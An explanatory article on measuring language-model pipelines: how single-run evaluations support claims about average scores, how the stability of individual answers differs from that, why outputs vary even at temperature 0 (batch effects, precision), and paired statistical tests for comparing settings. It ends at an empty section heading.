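# Single-run and repeated-run evaluation of language-model pipelines: average trends and the stability of individual answers

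## The average score and the stability of one answer

A language-model pipeline includes everything between a question and its score: model calls, document search, tools, intermediate steps and the grader that marks the answer. Researchers usually evaluate a pipeline by averaging its scores on a set of questions. But the same pipeline can answer the same question differently on two attempts. One reason is that language models choose their words partly at random. An evaluation can therefore measure both how well the pipeline does on average and how consistently it answers a particular question. Many studies run each version of a pipeline only once and compare the averages. A single run is far better suited to measuring average performance than consistency.

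Suppose a team has a pipeline that looks up passages in an archive and answers from them. The team puts the same 500 questions to it under two settings. Under setting A the pipeline reads three passages per question and gets 350 right. Under setting B it reads ten and gets 370 right, so the score rises from 70% to 74%. (The example is invented, numbers included.)

Twenty more right answers are some evidence that B is better than A on average. How strong that evidence is depends on how much such scores vary by chance. Another reader may care about question 17, which the pipeline happened to get right under B, and want to know whether it would give the same answer tomorrow. The 74% score is little help with that, because it pools question 17 with 499 others.

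### Runs, conditions and success probabilities

A and B are two *conditions*, or fixed configurations of the pipeline that a study compares. A *run* is one pass of the whole pipeline over all the questions. The team used a *single-run design*, with one run per condition, so each question has one outcome under A and one under B. If the team had run each condition five times, independently and on the same questions, the design would have been a *repeated-run design* with K = 5.

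The claim that the average rises from A to B describes a *directional trend*. It is based on *paired differences*, which are B's score minus A's score on each question. If the pipeline got question 17 wrong under A (0) and right under B (1), the paired difference is +1. Over all 500 questions, the differences average +0.04, which is the 4-point rise.

Each question i has a *success probability*, p_i, the chance that the pipeline gets it right on a fresh run. If p_17 is 0.9, then about 90 of 100 fresh runs get question 17 right. This probability can't be observed directly, because one run yields only a 1 or a 0. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it as the average score over infinitely many askings of the same question. The difference between a single score and that average is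 a random component. The paper being summarized, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), writes this as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where s_i is the score, x_i is the mean and ε_i is the random component. For right-or-wrong marking, x_i is just p_i. With p_i = 0.9, a right answer scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and a wrong one scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The random component averages out to zero because +0.1 occurs nine times as often as −0.9.

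### How often two runs disagree

Take one question with success probability p and run the pipeline on it twice. The outcomes differ if the pipeline is right and then wrong, which has probability p(1 − p), or wrong and then right, which has probability (1 − p)p. Add them:

chance that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

A question that the pipeline gets right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) changes outcome between two runs almost one time in five, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The chance of a change is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5.

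The multiplication assumes that the runs are independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that caching by the provider would break this assumption. If the service stores its first reply and sends it again, the two runs agree whatever the value of p.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single outcome (its average squared distance from p), so the chance of disagreement is twice that variance.

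| Success probability p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that five runs are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is *pass^k* for k = 5, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or 0.97 for p = 0.5 and k = 5.

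Researchers also measure stability on other scales, and values on different scales are not directly comparable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, use the share of runs that return the most common answer, so 14 out of 20 is 70%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. For a question with two possible answers and p = 0.7, the same behaviour gives a 70% share for the most common answer, a 58% chance that two runs agree, and a squared measure of 0.16.

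### Variation within questions and between them

Suppose we could see the success probabilities of all 500 questions under B, and that 300 have p = 0.9, 100 have p = 0.8, and 100 have p = 0.2. The average is (270 + 80 + 20) / 500 = 0.74, as in the example.

*Within-question variance* measures the variation that comes from rerunning. It is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the questions, which here is (300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.16 + 100 × 0.16) / 500 = 0.118. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose outcome differs between two runs of the same condition. On average it is twice the within-question variance, or 0.236 here. If the team reran condition B unchanged, it should expect about 118 of the 500 outcomes to change. But the score would stay close to 74%, because on average 59 questions would go from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

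*Between-question variance* measures how much the p_i differ from question to question. It is the average squared distance of the p_i from 0.74, here 0.074. The two variances add up to the total variance of the marks, 0.192, or 0.74 × 0.26. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the between-question share of that total, here 0.39.

A quite different pipeline could have the same average by getting 370 questions right every time and 130 wrong every time. Its within-question variance and flip rate would be zero, all 0.192 of its variance would lie between questions, and its ICC would be 1. This example illustrates Rabanser and colleagues' objection that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

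The names for these two variances differ between papers, but the arithmetic is the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the within-question part "prediction" variance and the between-question part "data" variance. Zhou and colleagues call them "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and Miller calls them "mean conditional variance" and "variance of the conditional mean".

### Same mark, same answer, right answer

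The flip rate measures changes in whether an answer is marked right or wrong, and that mark can stay the same while the answer changes. Suppose question 17 asks for the year a treaty took effect, and the right answer is 1987. If one run gives 1978 and another gives 1992, both score zero, but someone who relied on the answer has received two different dates. Ning and Li (2026) note in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, their work on question answering with retrieval, that accuracy figures do not capture a change from one wrong answer to another.

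The grade can also change when the answer doesn't. For example, two runs might both produce the answer 1987, but a language-model grader accepts it in one run and rejects it in the other. This counts as a flip because the grader is part of the pipeline.

Runs can give the same answer in different words. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) therefore count the questions on which all runs produce identical text separately from those on which all runs produce the same extracted answer. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree only on the extracted answer. The difference will not matter to a human reader, but it might matter to a program that has to parse the reply. For some questions, it isn't obvious what counts as the same answer. Two lists of recommended products can contain the same items in a different order, which matters if the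 reader only looks at the top one.

*Per-question stability* is how much repeated runs agree on one question. Anyone who reports it has to say whether the agreement is in outcome, answer or wording.

Stability in any of these senses is separate from correctness. A pipeline that always fails a question (p = 0) has a stable outcome, and if it makes the same mistake each time, its answer is stable too. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) note in *Ask Again*, a paper on AI search engines, that answers that vary may each list valid options. Some evaluations therefore measure agreement and correctness separately. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, reports both pass^k and the share of cases on which all k attempts return the same verdict, correct or not. A case with five identical wrong verdicts and a case whose verdict keeps changing both fail pass^k,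 and only the agreement figure distinguishes them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), on legal documents, likewise counts consistently wrong labels as the "same answer" and reports what share of the unanimous answers are right.

Stability describes the spread of answers over many calls. It is different from confidence, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, following earlier work, use to mean how certain a model is that one particular answer is correct.

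### These 500 questions, or questions like them

"B is better than A on average" can mean that B does better on these 500 questions, or that it does better across the wider universe of similar questions they represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first kind of performance "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *New Report*, which announced its guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026.

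The choice changes the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one. On the fixed-set reading the questions would be the same in any repeat of the study, so only rerunning can move the score. For one run of N questions:

standard error, fixed set = √(within-question variance / N)

With the success probabilities supposed above, that is √(0.118 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. On the wider-population reading the team might have drawn 500 other questions, some harder and some easier, and the between-question variance comes in as well:

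standard error, wider population = √((within-question variance + between-question variance) / N)

That gives √(0.192 / 500), or about 2.0 points. The gap between the two standard errors is widest for the pipeline that always gets the same 370 questions right. Its fixed-set standard error is zero because every run scores exactly 74%, but its standard error for the wider population is still 2.0 points. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses a similar extreme case, in which half the questions are always solved and half never are. The example shows how badly the wider-population formula misstates the noise when the goal is to measure performance on the fixed set.

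Statisticians disagree about which reading should be the default. Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely the real target, because most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability. The exceptions would be cases like a driving test with published questions or a handful of important open problems. Miller bases the whole framework on the wider population. Ye accepts the fixed set in more cases, such as comparing two models on the same published problems, but grants that broad questions about what a training method does to a model usually concern the population. The choice depends largely on how a study words its conclusion. The fixed-set reading is enough to support "B beat A on this benchmark", but people want to write sentences like "Reading ten passages helps", which need the wider reading, so Wang's default looks like the safer of the two.

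This dispute does not apply to question 17, because its success probability would be the same whichever other questions were sampled. A flip rate averaged over 500 questions does depend on which questions are in the set, so Busch-Geertsema and colleagues limit their averages to the prompts they used.

### Who needs the average and who needs stability

A researcher who ranks retrieval methods needs the average score. For that purpose, it doesn't much matter which 118 outcomes would change on a rerun, because run-to-run changes on single questions largely cancel out over a large set.

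A person with a single legal or medical question wants a high probability of success on that question, which a high average score does not guarantee. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge who had settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. It would have been no defence that the judge's rulings were sound on average. Similarly, if a pipeline has p = 0.5 on a client's question, the client is getting a coin toss, whatever the score on the other 499. Stability does not guarantee a high probability of success either, but it is something a person can test without an answer key, by asking twice. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the person has learned less, because the pipeline may be repeating a mistake.

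Operators who change a working system may need to know both its average score and the stability of its individual answers. Ning and Li distinguish *utility*, whether the new version is better on average, from *compatibility*, whether it still gives the answers that people and other software rely on. Stored answers, automated tests and human decisions may all depend on the old behaviour, so an update can raise the average and still cause problems. Both measures can also be needed when a language model judges other models' answers. The average may be enough if only the final ranking matters, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) recommends reporting both aggregate and individual-level results when people act on individual verdicts.

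## Why the same pipeline gives different answers

Suppose question 17 asks what year a treaty took effect. The pipeline first uses a language model to turn the question into a search query. The archive's search engine returns ten passages, a second model call answers from them, and a grader marks the answer. Any of these steps can vary by chance, and a change at an early step alters the input to all the later ones.

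### From the query to the grade

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives a score z_i to every token i in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If "treaty" scores 2, "agreement" scores 1 and there are no other candidates, the software picks "treaty" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 it always picks the top-scoring token (*greedy decoding*). Many pipelines use a higher temperature because greedy decoding tends to make open-ended text generic or repetitive, as ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains.

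The software adds each chosen token to the text before the model scores the next one. After "treaty" the query might continue "entry into force", and after "agreement" it might continue "effective date". The two queries can bring back different passages even if the search engine always returns the same results for the same query. A live web search adds more variation because pages and rankings change.

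Tools can also fail. If a search request times out and the pipeline treats the timeout as an empty result, the model will answer without evidence. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Anthropic ran a coding benchmark under six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations, partly because tight limits caused spurious failures. This gap is between fixed configurations, so it doesn't measure variation between reruns. But on a shared machine, where free memory depends on what else is running, the same failures could occur in some runs and not others.

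Some pipelines let a model decide how many searches to make, or pass work from one model to another, and each extra call gives two runs another chance to diverge. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for AI agents, reports five trials each of four systems on ten episodes of conversation. The standard deviation of overall accuracy (roughly, how far a typical trial is from the average) was at most 0.02 for every system. On a task that asks for all the past values of a fact in order, it was 0.15 for a system whose agent makes several model calls per question, and 0.04 to 0.09 for the other three. *MEME* attributes the difference to the agent's loop of calls. That is plausible, but the systems differ in other ways, and one of the three got almost nothing right on this task, which left its score little room to vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, also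 reports that coding agents' scores vary between runs, even at temperature 0.

The grader may be a language model too, in which case its verdict on an unchanged answer can vary for all the same reasons.

Finally, the model may change between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name, and that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help customers notice. Unlike random variation, which differs from run to run, an update affects all later runs. Ten runs on one afternoon would probably all use the old version, and ten more a month later the new one. If the team ran setting A before an update and setting B after it, the effect of the update could be mistaken for that of reading ten passages. Alternating runs of A and B would guard against this.

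### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes the random draw, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output. Some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do not offer greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a user tries to set the temperature of such a model. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. When the study sent one prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature 0, the model gave the same correct answer with two different derivations.

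Output also varies on models that do accept the setting. The early systematic measurement is by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, the published version of their earlier preprint. They put eight multiple-choice tasks to five hosted models, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. They call the share of questions with identical text in all ten runs TARr@10, and the share with the same extracted answer TARa@10. Accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, and the agreement measures ranged widely:

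| Model and task | Same text ten times (TARr@10) | Same answer ten times (TARa@10) | Right all ten times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 34% | 39% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 3% | 75% |

On the 100 college mathematics questions (second row), GPT-4o got 44 right every time, 12 wrong every time, and the other 44 right in some runs and wrong in others. It gave the same answer in all ten runs on 50 questions, which were the 44 it always got right and 6 of the 12 it always got wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more stable on this task but much less accurate.

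These models are several generations old, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, but the study is still good evidence that temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable output. Its evidence about the cause is weaker, because Atil and colleagues could not look inside the hosted services. They suspected the methods providers use to serve many users at once. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, gave repeatable output on their own hardware without those optimizations.

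### How other people's requests change an answer

Later work explained how this happens. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

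A model's token scores come from an enormous number of such additions. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that the scores vary mainly because of changes in the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. The graphics processor (GPU) runs routines called *kernels*, which divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter the rounding in the answer to question 17. The server would return the same replies if all the requests were the same again, but no single customer can arrange that. A popular alternative explanation is that the GPU does many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. According to the article, this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same matrix multiplication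 on the same GPU gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

Rounding usually makes no difference, because the most likely token is far ahead of the next one. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, rounding can swap their order, and the rest of the reply can then change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

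The size of the effect depends on how many digits the computer keeps. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They compared three number formats: BF16, a common 16-bit format with low precision; FP16, which is somewhat more precise; and the 32-bit format FP32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

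AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. Yuan and colleagues also deliberately changed the hardware, and a team that keeps to one machine and one batch size should see less variation. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Yet the text of its replies diverged between set-ups on over 90% of those problems, against 2.2% in FP32, although many of the differing replies must have reached the same final answer.

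Reasoning models varied more than the others in these tests. They write longer replies, so near-ties have more chances to occur, and their top two tokens are often very close in probability. In one example from the paper, "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%).

Rounding also affects the output at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the shifts are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. At these temperatures, though, the pipeline's output would usually vary between runs even with perfect arithmetic.

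### The cost of identical output

Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, but this slows the model or uses more memory. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with its default kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42. FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. The slowdown from FP32 depends on the hardware and the model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that FP32 calculation increased delay by only 38% on one type of GPU.

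vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open models, now include deterministic modes. These can be expensive on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The guarantee also has gaps. *Vosti* (2026) found that both modes still produced mismatched token scores when its researchers varied other serving conditions, such as whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. Vosti's own system closes those gaps and generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but it is still slower than the ordinary modes. *CoRun* (2026) takes another approach, which is to control the size of the batches instead of rewriting the kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

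Preventing rounding from changing a model's answers is becoming more practical, and someone who runs an open model can now choose to do it. A customer of a closed hosted model usually can't, and has to treat rounding as another source of random variation.

### Rerunning only the last step

Full reruns are expensive, so it is tempting to save the ten passages and repeat only the call that answers from them. Suppose the search finds the text of the treaty in 60% of runs. With the text, the model answers question 17 correctly 95% of the time, and without it 5% of the time. The success probability of the whole pipeline is then

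p_17 = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

and two full runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.48. If the team repeats only the answering step, two repeats disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10, whichever passages it saved. The team will also get the success probability badly wrong. It will estimate about 95% if the saved passages include the treaty and about 5% if they don't.

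The general rule comes from splitting the variance. Let q be the chance that the last step succeeds, given what the earlier steps produced. Then

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

For question 17, the total variance is 0.242, of which 0.048 comes from the last step and 0.194 from the earlier steps. Repeating only the last step holds the earlier steps fixed, so it misses their contribution, which is four-fifths of the variance.

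If the earlier steps really are deterministic, q is the same in every run, so running them only once loses nothing. The later steps still need repeating. MEME's stability check left out two systems that use plain text retrieval, on the grounds that their retrieval is deterministic. But both use a hosted model to write the answers, and the check did not resample those calls or the grading, so it did not measure how much these two systems vary.

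A team can also repeat only part of a pipeline by accident, if later runs reuse stored search results or a searchable index or memory that a model built during the first run. *MEME* avoided reusing memory in the four systems it reran by having each one rebuild its memory from the original conversations.

### Separating the agent from the grader

Repeating one step is useful for a different purpose, finding out where the variation comes from. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-ToolSandBox* for a benchmark of 258 tasks in which an agent reads images and operates simulated phone apps. One language model plays the user and another grades the agent's work. For two agents, the researchers repeated everything three times, with a fresh environment, user and agent each time. Separately, they had the grader mark one fixed set of recorded attempts three times.

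| Agent | Standard deviation of the score, everything repeated | Standard deviation of the score, only grading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

In the second row, full repeats vary less than grading alone, even though they include the grader's variation along with everything else. This is probably because three runs are far too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the standard deviation goes from about half the estimate to six times it. The table suggests that the grader contributes a substantial part of the variation, but it can't show how large a part.

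Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small and do not change the ranking of the models in the repeated runs. This conclusion applies to averages. On a set of this size, we would expect a standard deviation of 1.21 points if about 20 tasks changed outcome between two runs.

Rerunning the same grader does not show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Changing the grader creates a new condition, which can reveal differences that reruns miss. KIMI 2.6 scored 41.5% with the benchmark's usual grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 50.4% when Gemini 3.0 Flash marked the same attempts. That 8.9-point gap is more than ten times the grader's own standard deviation.

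### Votes inside a run

Some pipelines ask the model for several answers and return the most common one. If five answers all use the same retrieved passages, they repeat only the last step, so they are not five repeats of the whole pipeline.

Suppose the pipeline takes five votes on question 17, with the same probabilities as before. If the search found the treaty, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If it didn't, the majority is right 0.1% of the time. Voting almost removes the randomness of the answering step, and in about three-quarters of runs all five votes are right or all five are wrong. But the whole pipeline is still right in only 60% of runs, and two runs still disagree with probability 0.48, so agreement among the votes is a very misleading measure of stability.

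If each vote includes its own search, the votes are repeat runs of a simpler pipeline that searches and answers once. The voting pipeline produces only one final answer per run, so the team has to repeat the whole vote to find out how stable that answer is.

### What a fixed seed does

Software generates "random" numbers with a formula, and a *seed* is the starting value for that formula. The same seed produces the same numbers in the same order. If everything else in the pipeline also repeats exactly, each question will get the same answer on every run.

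Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs and lets other people check a result, but it does not show how typical the result is. With p_17 = 0.59, about 59% of seeds lead to a right answer and 41% to a wrong one. Ten runs with seed 42 repeat a single draw, so their flip rate is zero, even though two independent runs on the same question would disagree almost half the time.

Running a pipeline with deterministic kernels also doesn't show how often an ordinary server would give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts about Feynman with ordinary kernels and 1,000 identical copies of one text with deterministic kernels.

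A team that wants both reproducibility and a measure of stability can use a different seed for each run and record them all. Anyone can then recreate a run, and the differences between runs show how much the outcome depends on random draws. This only works for randomness that the seed controls. The hosted models that Atil and colleagues tested gave varying outputs even with a fixed seed, and a seed doesn't control a live search engine or a provider's updates.

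## What one run per condition shows about averages

Even with so many sources of variation, one run per condition is usually enough to estimate an average over hundreds of independent questions. The team has only one mark per question under each setting, but the spread among the 500 marks already includes the random variation in individual answers.

### Why single marks are enough

Suppose the team picks a question at random and runs setting B on it once. If the average success probability is p̄, the mark is 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p̄(1 − p̄). The within-question and between-question variances must add up to this total, and a little algebra confirms it:

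within-question variance = average of p_i(1 − p_i) = p̄ − average of p_i²

between-question variance = average of (p_i − p̄)² = average of p_i² − p̄²

sum = p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄)

The average of p_i² depends on how stable the answers to each question are, but it cancels out of the total variance. So B and the pipeline that always gets the same 370 questions right have the same total variance, and therefore the same error bar on the average.

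Miller estimates the total variance from the marks themselves. If s_i is the mark on question i, s̄ is the average mark and N is the number of questions,

standard error = √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

For right-or-wrong marks, this nearly equals √(s̄(1 − s̄)/N), which for B again gives the wider-population figure of 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 70.2% to 77.8%. The interval is conservative for a claim about these 500 questions only.

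Lowering the temperature may make answers more repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily make the average more precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The within-question variance is 1/6 and the between-question variance is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. Within-question variance falls to zero, but between-question variance rises to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern in differences between real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from rerunning at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the average itself. If the success probabilities in Miller's example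 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0.

### Comparing A and B question by question

If the team had only the two averages, it would combine their standard errors to get √(2.05² + 1.96²), or 2.8 points. The 4-point rise would then be 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time (p = 0.16).

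But the team gave both settings the same questions, so it can compare the marks one by one:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Wrong under A | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

The paired difference is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 400. Miller's paired standard error is the ordinary formula applied to these differences:

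variance of the differences = (60 + 40)/500 − 0.04² = 0.198

standard error = √(0.198/500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points

The rise is now two standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Pairing helps because a question that is hard under A tends to be hard under B, and subtracting one mark from the other removes that shared difficulty. The random variation in individual answers remains, so the scatter of the differences includes the within-question variance of both settings. One run of each is therefore enough to estimate the standard error of the rise.

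McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, gives the same answer from the 100 changed marks alone. If neither setting were better, a changed mark would be equally likely to go up or down. The statistic is

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.046. Its square root is 2, the number of standard errors found above. Wang shows that this test, the direct variance calculation and the bootstrap (which redraws the questions many times by computer) agree closely. Some of the 100 marks would have changed if the team had simply rerun A, but the test doesn't require anyone to know how many.

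This is fairly weak evidence. The exact probability that 100 fair coin tosses split 60–40 or more unevenly is p = 0.057, which is so close to the conventional 5% threshold that it matters little which side it falls on.

A team can also use these quantities to plan. For one run per condition, Miller's sample-size formula comes down to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (true difference)²

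where 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With a variance of 0.198 and a true difference of 4 points, the team needs about 970 questions. With 500, it would detect a real 4-point improvement only about half the time, so a non-significant result would have been poor evidence that B is no better. Miller's own example, with a smaller variance and a 3-point difference, also comes to just under 1,000 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least that many.

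### A rule of thumb for published scores

Readers of a published table usually can't see the marks on individual questions, so they can't compute a paired standard error. Wang measured the noise in paired differences for all pairs of models on many benchmarks and, among pairs with similar accuracy, found a simple pattern:

variance of the difference ≈ p(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy of either model, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. In the running example, the rule gives 2.0 or 2.1 points, depending on which setting's accuracy is used for p, and the true figure was 2.0. Two scores near 70% on a 500-question benchmark therefore need to differ by about 4 points before a reader can trust their order. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models near 50% need to be about 8 points apart.

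The rule works when the two sets of marks have a correlation of about one half, because the variance of their difference is 2(1 − correlation) × p(1 − p). That correlation isn't guaranteed. Wang derives it by assuming that both models have the same success probability on each question and that these probabilities follow a particular U-shaped distribution. The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, because their marks are then nearly independent. Some closely related coding systems also departed from the pattern, because one of them used a deterministic filter instead of generating a fresh answer, which would have added noise. Two settings of one pipeline could be similarly close, so a team that has the marks should compute the paired standard error instead of relying on the rule.

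### Trends across several conditions

A study with several ordered conditions can have better evidence for a trend than for any single gap. Suppose the team had also run settings with four, six and eight passages, once each, and the scores were:

| Passages read | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 71% | 72% | 73% | 74% |

Each step is 1 point, or half a standard error, which is too small to distinguish any two neighbouring settings. But all five scores are in the order the team predicted. If the number of passages made no difference to any question, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders would be equally likely (ignoring ties), and the predicted order would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring (p = 0.008).

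This test works only if the team predicts the order before seeing the scores. If the team would also have counted a steady fall as support, the probability of a match by luck doubles to 1 in 60. If it could have explained any order afterwards, the order is not evidence. The test is also weak when there are few conditions, because three scores fall in a predicted order by luck one time in six.

A fitted line uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The best line through these five scores rises 1 point per step, with a standard error of 0.45 if every pair of settings has a paired standard error of 2.0 points. The slope is therefore 2.2 standard errors above zero (two-sided p = 0.025), compared with 2.0 for the gap between three and ten passages. Fitting a line adds only modest evidence because the two end settings provide most of the information about the slope. The added evidence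 supports the claim that scores tend to rise with more passages, but doesn't show that eight passages score higher than six.

### The same change on several benchmarks

Repeating the comparison on other benchmarks can also strengthen a single-run study. If reading ten passages makes no difference, B should beat A on about half of the benchmarks. A sign test on the number of wins gives a two-sided p of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, for eight wins out of eight, and 0.07 for seven out of eight.

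Wang recommends a method that also uses the size of each win. It divides each benchmark's difference by its standard error to get a z-score, adds up the k z-scores, and divides the sum by √k. If B wins by only one standard error on each of eight benchmarks, none of the wins is convincing, but the combined score is 8/√8 = 2.8 (p = 0.005). Analysts can give more weight to benchmarks they think matter more. Wang advises against averaging accuracies, because including a noisy benchmark of about 100 questions can give a worse result than using a 10,000-question benchmark alone.

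These tests require independent results. The paper that introduced the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic compared 25 models on 100 published school problems and on new versions with changed names and numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the published problems was more than one standard deviation from the centre of the new scores, often above it, and the paper suggested that models had seen the published problems in training. A count of 21 out of 25 would normally be overwhelming evidence, but these are not 25 independent trials, because all the models answered the same 100 published problems.

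The trend may be real but have a cause other than memorization. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that the new versions of the problems can contain larger numbers. For one problem template, the post estimates that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would get all the sums right 82% of the time with the benchmark's number ranges and 87% with ranges closer to the original problem. More runs would not distinguish this explanation from memorization.

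### Small sets of questions

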